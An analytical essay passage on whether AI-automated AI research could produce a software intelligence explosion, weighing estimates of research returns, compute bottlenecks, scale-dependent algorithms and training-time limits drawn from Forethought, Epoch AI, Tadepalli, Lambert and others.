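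### Research without a ready-made score

In the "shadow evaluations" co-led by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers it was unlikely to have seen. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected its attempts.

This seems to conflict with the results above, but the tests used different tasks and different ways of judging success.

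| Test | AI's task | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Improve a training program | Loss on held-out text |
| Anthropic's speed test | Make a training program faster | A timer and correctness checks |
| TasteVal | Choose and interpret experiments | Score on hidden test data |
| Shadow evaluations | Answer the question of a research paper | The paper's authors |

The models also differ. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, so it was probably somewhat less efficient than the best expert even with a clear score to aim for. Opus 5.5 might have done better on the two papers. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. Authors who have spent months on a question may judge an unfamiliar approach harshly, but they may also notice errors that no automatic score would detect.

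Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence that having a score makes a difference. They created versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a hidden test existed but not how it worked, and had no validation data to practise on. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with had still been able to see their scores. But the model had to work out how to measure progress, as researchers do all the time. It usually built its own test from public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden data.

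Research also involves deciding what to try next. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes without being better than the researcher at directing research.

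As in mathematics, skill at choosing which problem to study is harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Initially, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance. After they had discussed their ratings and only the comparisons they were confident in had been kept, Anthropic estimated agreement with the final labels at 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Even perfect agreement with the labels would show only that a model had learned what researchers prefer, which may not be what works.

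How much this weakness matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at much of that work. Jaffe and Sherburn are more cautious because the gains they measured came from tuning and adapting known methods. Progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. Measuring loss after five minutes of training can't settle this, since a new approach may perform worse than a well-tuned old one until researchers have spent months improving it.

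## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate

AI already does part of AI research, so each better model can help build the next. The reply's fourth premise is that this feedback speeds up progress. However, improvements tend to get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

The most important case for the ceiling objection is a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software on a fixed stock of hardware. Software here means everything except the machines, including algorithms, training data and code. If every round of improvement required new chips, chip factories would limit the pace, but better software can run on the machines a company already has.

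### The feedback loop and its threshold

Suppose a company's hardware can run 1,000 automated researchers, and those researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the compute. The company can then run 2,000 of them on the same hardware. If the next halving takes less than twice as much work as the first, the larger team will find it faster than the smaller team found the first. If it takes more than twice as much, the larger team will need longer.

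Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens while doing a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, the hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

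The returns to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let *S* be software efficiency, measured by how many automated researchers the hardware can run, and let *R* be all the research effort so far. In suitable units:

*S* = *R*^*r*

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But there are also twice as many researchers as during the previous doubling, so they get through the work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, divided by the time for the last one, is:

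2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
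| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 0.75 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 87 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months, which is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall. If *r* is below 1, automating research could still cause a large jump in the pace of progress, but the pace would then decline.

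For several years, progress just below the threshold would also look much like progress just above it. With *r* = 0.95, the ten doublings would take 5.9 years, and with *r* = 1.05 they would take 4.3, though only the second process would be accelerating.

### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate *r* from human-run research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. They measure efficiency by how much compute a new method needs to match an older system's score. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. If the number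 of researchers had doubled every 20 months over the same period, *r* would be 20/16 = 1.25.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a subfield. Their central estimates of *r* for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for acceleration if AI took over all of the research and *r* stayed the same. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

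Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Their calculation uses a second number, λ, the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling time is then 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times the previous one. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but a smaller λ makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual.

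Averaged over the three subfields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of λ is 1.40, and *r* is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume a smaller gain because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same *r*, the tenfold increase would take about three years instead of one and a half.

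### How much progress could fit into a year

The size of an intelligence explosion also depends on how fast progress is when it starts and how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold hardware fixed and guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. This guess draws on several sources, including a survey of five researchers.

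For *r*, they start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times. They double it because more efficient training can also produce more capable AI, and raise it again, to about 4, because most measurements ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers in the past could look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they expect returns to worsen before full automation arrives, which brings the median to 1.2.

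The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden therefore let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

These are years of total progress at recent rates. In the simulation, half of that progress comes from software and half from growing compute, so three years of total progress means six years of software progress. If software progress became 8 times as fast and stayed that fast, it would pass six years' worth within the first year. Ten years of total progress in one year would require software to improve at an average of 20 times its recent pace, which in most cases means that progress has to keep accelerating after the initial jump.

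Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They conclude from the simulations that progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year, and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

### More tasks and cheaper work

These calculations assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

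Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks at almost no cost, but people have to do the rest. How much the human tasks limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If σ is 0, extra work can't make up for the shortage at all, and research is at most 10 times as productive as with people alone, the same limit as in the formula for a laboratory where waiting takes up 10% of each cycle. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. Making AI cheaper still can't raise this limit, so for progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more of the remaining tasks.

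Making AI more capable without making it more efficient isn't enough to accelerate progress. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much computing power to run as before, a fixed stock of hardware supplies the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. The AI workforce then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires two returns to be above 1. The first is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress and compares them with staff growth at leading AI companies. Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff doubled about 1.24 times a year, so the return is 1.33/1.24, or about 1.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

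The second return, for capability, is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. The best models' time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. METR timed people on 96 tasks, and Tadepalli infers from the task lengths that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting estimate of the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

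Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and only the return for capability was above 1 in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint, since its return was lower in 80% of the simulations.

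That result assumes that METR's tasks represent AI research well. But those tasks have a clear measure of success, and an AI system that can finish longer ones may still be poor at choosing what to study. If so, capability could be the tighter constraint after all. The model also does not fully capture the benefit if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, because it would count this only as a gain in efficiency on tasks AI could already do.

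Estimates of efficiency progress alone differ enough to change the answer. The lowest of Tadepalli's four sources would imply a return of about 0.1. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study estimated about 3-fold. Dividing MIRI's rate by the same growth in staff would give a return between 3 and 5. Tadepalli's figure mainly concerns the cost of running models, so this return can't directly replace it.

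### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is improving AI, but expects friction to keep the process gradual. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that an intelligence explosion requires a loop in which each model produces a bigger improvement than the last without losing efficiency, and he describes three sources of loss.

One argument against acceleration is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's loss on held-out text, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Lambert writes that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, attracted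 great excitement while he was a doctoral student but never changed how he worked.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also tend to propose similar solutions because they are copies of similar models. The last source of loss, which Lambert considers less important, is that executives have to divide scarce compute between projects and are unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars of it freely.

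*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) roughly estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs instead of better methods.

The best reply to Lambert is that progress can accelerate despite friction. Human researchers also duplicated work, competed for budgets and used up the easy ideas, and most estimates of *r* based on their work are still above 1. To prevent an explosion, friction would have to be worse for AI than it was for people, or worse in the future than in the past. One reason it might be worse for AI is that AI copies are similar to each other.

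Some of the other friction comes from human supervision and would shrink if AI could do the supervising. For example, people wouldn't have to think of 300 tasks a day if a model could assign them. Companies might not hold back compute either, because if automated researchers were quickly making models cheaper to run, the savings could pay for the experiments. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop.

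The real disagreement is over whether AI can do the supervising. Since Lambert wrote, Claude Opus 5.5 has chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts on the TasteVal tasks, but those tasks came with a reliable score. So Lambert's argument that narrow skill may not turn into skill at research as a whole still has force. But the argument doesn't show that *r* is below 1, and he doesn't estimate *r*.

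Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This is hard to test because the shape of a trend depends on the measure of progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of chess programs. Their ratings have risen roughly linearly, but each fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so those odds have risen roughly exponentially.

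The trends in AI capabilities are similarly ambiguous. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, the best models have gained steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. An acceleration caused by one new method doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

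### Whether past returns would continue

All of the quantitative estimates extrapolate from returns measured while people did most of the research and compute grew rapidly. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI would do most of the research and compute would stay the same, a situation that has never occurred.

Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of AI models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help much more when a model uses a lot of compute. Researchers may therefore have kept improving efficiency partly because they had more and more hardware, in which case *r* would be lower on fixed hardware.

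Other errors could mean that the true value of *r* is higher than estimated. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training. The estimates may also give too little weight to capability, since a single brilliant researcher can sometimes do what many average ones can't. Counting authors can bias the result either way, because researchers often borrow ideas from subfields that the count leaves out.

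The equations come from the study of economic growth, where economists have tested them on growth of a few percent a year. Growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. Some research problems also have to be solved in sequence, so a million extra researchers might not solve them sooner. Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but also leaves out the compute they need for experiments.

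Better measurements of recent progress would help, but they couldn't confirm or rule out explosive growth, which Ord shows depends on returns over the whole path ahead. A laboratory might find that *r* was 1.4 over the last hundredfold improvement and still get 0.8 over the next. Ord suggests also tracking how *r* changes over time and how long each round of improvement takes.

METR (2026) published a note on related work by nine economists, two of whom wrote the note. These two list several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data or compute and improvements that help AI research but little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is central to the argument.

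### Where software progress might level off

Software can't improve forever. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert, so at some point *r* has to fall below 1. If that point is near, any intelligence explosion would be small.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that software could become about 10 trillion times (13 orders of magnitude) as efficient. They start by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume the human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and guess that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. If a computer operation is as useful as one in the brain, AI training could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning.

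They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways of learning better than people do. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, often from poor material, and evolution was limited to brains that fit in a skull and run on slow signals. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle.

Much of this is guesswork, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge by calling their work a rough research note. If training took 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁹, the total would fall by two orders of magnitude. The gains would also far exceed any on record. Davidson and Houlden, who use a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, note that the largest gain in training efficiency documented by Epoch AI is about two orders of magnitude over three years, for GPT-2-level models.

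Progress would probably start to slow long before it reached such a limit. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at their median of 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, when software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. Software could still improve enormously after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

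An explosion could also stop at a limit specific to the kind of AI that started it. Ord mentions that even an ideal neural network might fall far short of the best possible program for the same hardware. Training data could also run short, especially on things people know but have never written down. More efficient software can't substitute for information about the world that nobody has collected, so the data limit resembles the ceiling objection.

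Ord also questions whether acceleration could continue until software reached its limit. Each improvement takes time to find, build and put to use. AI might shorten this time greatly, but probably not to zero. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate once this time can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

AI could be disruptive even if progress stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without it.

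## Computing power and training time as physical limits

Experiments in AI research use chips and electricity, so a defender of the ceiling objection can argue that they are physical too, and that a shortage of compute would create the same bottleneck Kelly described in biology. Researchers have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a limited number of tests. Automated researchers might waste less of that hardware than people do, but once they had removed the waste, more thinking would add little. Because ideas get harder to find, each improvement would then take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow down.

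### A formula for thinking and compute

Economists use the constant-elasticity production function to describe how far one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

*Y* = (0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and it gives the elasticity of substitution:

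σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Tadepalli's σ compared research tasks with one another, whereas this one compares thinking with compute.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while thinking grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. With ρ = −1, the limit is twice today's pace, and the formula becomes the waiting-time formula for a laboratory that spends half its time waiting. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the square root of *K* × *L*, which has no upper limit. The table shows how much progress speeds up when only thinking increases.

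| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

A small increase in σ, from 0.83 to 0.91, raises the limit from 32 to 1,024. Yet with ten times the thinking, the bottom four rows differ by less than a third. Companies whose AI has only multiplied their research labour a few times would therefore struggle to tell from experience which row applies to them.

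Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing, close to the value in the second row. They argued that even this much dependence on a fixed input would end a software-driven intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

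### Evidence from four AI companies

The condition for acceleration also depends on the elasticity, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, acceleration can't continue unless each discovery makes the next one easier. But if discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they find implausible.

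One study tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

One version of the analysis uses staff and compute as inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and compute per employee rose faster than its relative price fell, so companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This gives σ = 2.58, which makes thinking and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves.

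The other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. The largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still moved money from staff to compute, which suggests that they needed the experiments and couldn't easily replace them with more thinking. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

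Chance doesn't easily explain why the two estimates disagree. Using the larger of the two standard errors in the study, the 95% interval is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the version with compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for the version with frontier experiments. The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate. It did, which favours the more pessimistic version with frontier experiments.

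But the pessimistic version also depends most on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to compare. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the model appears to fit the data so closely.

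The study has only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from job advertisements, guessed which chips each company was using, and had headcounts that didn't separate researchers from other staff. When they calculated compute prices differently, the optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a limit on the pace of progress, but with equal weights that limit would be about 325 times today's pace. The study shows that the answer may depend on whether researchers need experiments at nearly full scale, but it can't show whether compute will stop an intelligence explosion.

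### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. A washing-machine factory has few ways to turn extra thinking into extra machines. AI researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, test ideas on smaller models and make their code run faster.

TasteVal provides some evidence for the first of these, since the best AI model typically needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts. However, the tasks were small, and the saving might differ in experiments on frontier models.

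Experiments also need less compute as software improves. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. The formula holds compute fixed, but in this case the number of useful experiments grows along with the supply of thinking. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays the same if the largest models still use all the available compute.

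Forethought responds in its note that, over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet software progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. It is less conclusive for any one company, because a leading company's share of the world's compute may have grown.

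Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to an intelligence explosion, which could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. In the factory data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, possibly because companies eventually redesign production around the cheaper input. Factories take years to do this, but fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

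The factory estimates are also limited because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited thinking couldn't speed up progress that much. The survey was tiny and the answers were guesses, but they show how pessimistic the manufacturing figure is for a field in which ability varies so much.

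Davidson considers a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible, and a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because he derives ρ from his judgement about what unlimited thinking could do. In 2025 he gave a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion, meaning that software improvements within a single year would let the same hardware do the work of at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

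### Whether today's mix is balanced

Readers of Davidson's note criticised the formula for assuming that today's mix of thinking and compute is balanced. If a company had OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who thinks slowly, the formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights would predict that no amount of extra thinking could make the company more than 5.7 times as fast. Replacing that researcher with OpenAI's actual staff would surely achieve more than that. Likewise, a company with thousands of researchers but only an abacus could use the formula to conclude that modern chips would help it very little.

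The formula can allow for an unbalanced mix. Let *s* be the percentage by which progress would speed up if compute grew by 1% and thinking stayed the same. The limit with unlimited thinking is then:

*s*^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.4, *s* = 0.5 gives the limit of 5.7. The limit falls to 1.7 if compute is already the main constraint (*s* = 0.8) and rises to 56 if thinking is (*s* = 0.2). The starting mix can therefore matter as much as σ.

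AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more chips. This implies that both inputs are still valuable, but it doesn't justify equal weights, because the inputs may not be equally scarce. The same evidence is consistent with *s* = 0.2 or 0.8. The company with one slow researcher is different because it would have no use for more chips. Its *s* would be close to zero, so the formula would correctly predict a large gain from more staff.

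The field's history is harder to reconcile with a low σ. Since 2012, compute has grown far faster than the number of people doing AI research. If thinking and compute were poor substitutes, the extra chips should have become nearly worthless without more people to use them, but companies kept buying them. This argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier experiments, which may hardly have grown.

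### Whether small experiments are enough

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones to be a key question. If they do, researchers can test many ideas on a fixed stock of chips, but testing an idea that shows its value only at full scale may occupy much of a company's hardware.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ training operations, 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷, and, by extrapolation, about 91 times as efficient at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017. The smallest test would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage at that scale,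 but would still have shown that it was the better design. Small tests are more misleading when an idea makes small models worse and large ones better.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, they found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and 3.7-fold from better models. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Part of the difference may come from improvements that work best at large scale. But Patel and Han studied only public methods and the first stage of training, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

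During a software-driven intelligence explosion, companies couldn't keep enlarging their training runs to get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements that work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the new methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

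The correction would lower an *r* of 1.3 to about 1, the threshold for acceleration, because growth rates depend on logarithms and log 2.5 is about a quarter less than log 3.3. Davidson chose these numbers only to illustrate the method, and he asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

Companies evidently do not fully trust small tests. According to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the checks before a large training run now use as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. These checks are meant to prevent a mistake from wasting an expensive run, not to find new ideas, but they still use chips that researchers could have used for other experiments.

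### Better methods and more chips

AI companies have recently published more about how much their progress depends on compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of its models' pretraining losses (their losses before reinforcement learning). Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

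机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that "most" does not rule out that the largest models used more.

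Kaplan's two statements are compatible because the final training run is only one use of compute. Companies also need compute to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Better methods can evidently replace a larger final run. But this doesn't show that thinking can replace the experiments that produced those methods, because Anthropic had a great deal of compute as well as researchers.

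Past trends can't easily separate these explanations because staff, chips and methods all improved together from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Their model fits the steady growth of both compute and METR's time horizon over that period, and it predicts that AI progress would slow if compute growth did. But the model excludes a software-driven intelligence explosion by assumption, so its fit to past data is not evidence that one is impossible.

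A company's supply of chips isn't strictly fixed either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, so a leading company could get more by outbidding other users. Speeding up chip production would be harder. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a large acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

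### Waiting that more chips don't remove

Even a company with plenty of compute may have to wait three months or more for a large training run to finish. Each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips can shorten an update or let it use more text, but they can't run successive updates at the same time. For example, 500,000 updates of 15 seconds each take about 87 days.

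If every improvement required a new three-month training run, there could be only four rounds of improvement a year, however many researchers a company had. The fastest scenario in the earlier table, with a doubling time of 0.75 months, would then be impossible. But researchers can make some improvements without a full run, by making an existing model cheaper to operate, giving it better tools or training it further.

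Companies can also shorten the training run itself. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that chips using 300 megawatts could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ training operations in three months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take about a week to train. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold in a year, a run that takes three months today would take about two weeks a year from now on the same hardware. A company that uses the savings to train a more capable model won't get this reduction, but it could choose the shorter run instead.

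A company can also stop training early. In the scaling law described earlier, with α = 0.15, cutting training compute to a third raises the avoidable part of the loss by about 18%. A company in a hurry might accept that to finish in one month instead of three.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this dependence on sequence limits research more generally. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out this limit. In them, every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor.

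AI researchers couldn't avoid running experiments in sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each storing a single bit, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers need earlier results to decide which possibilities are worth testing.

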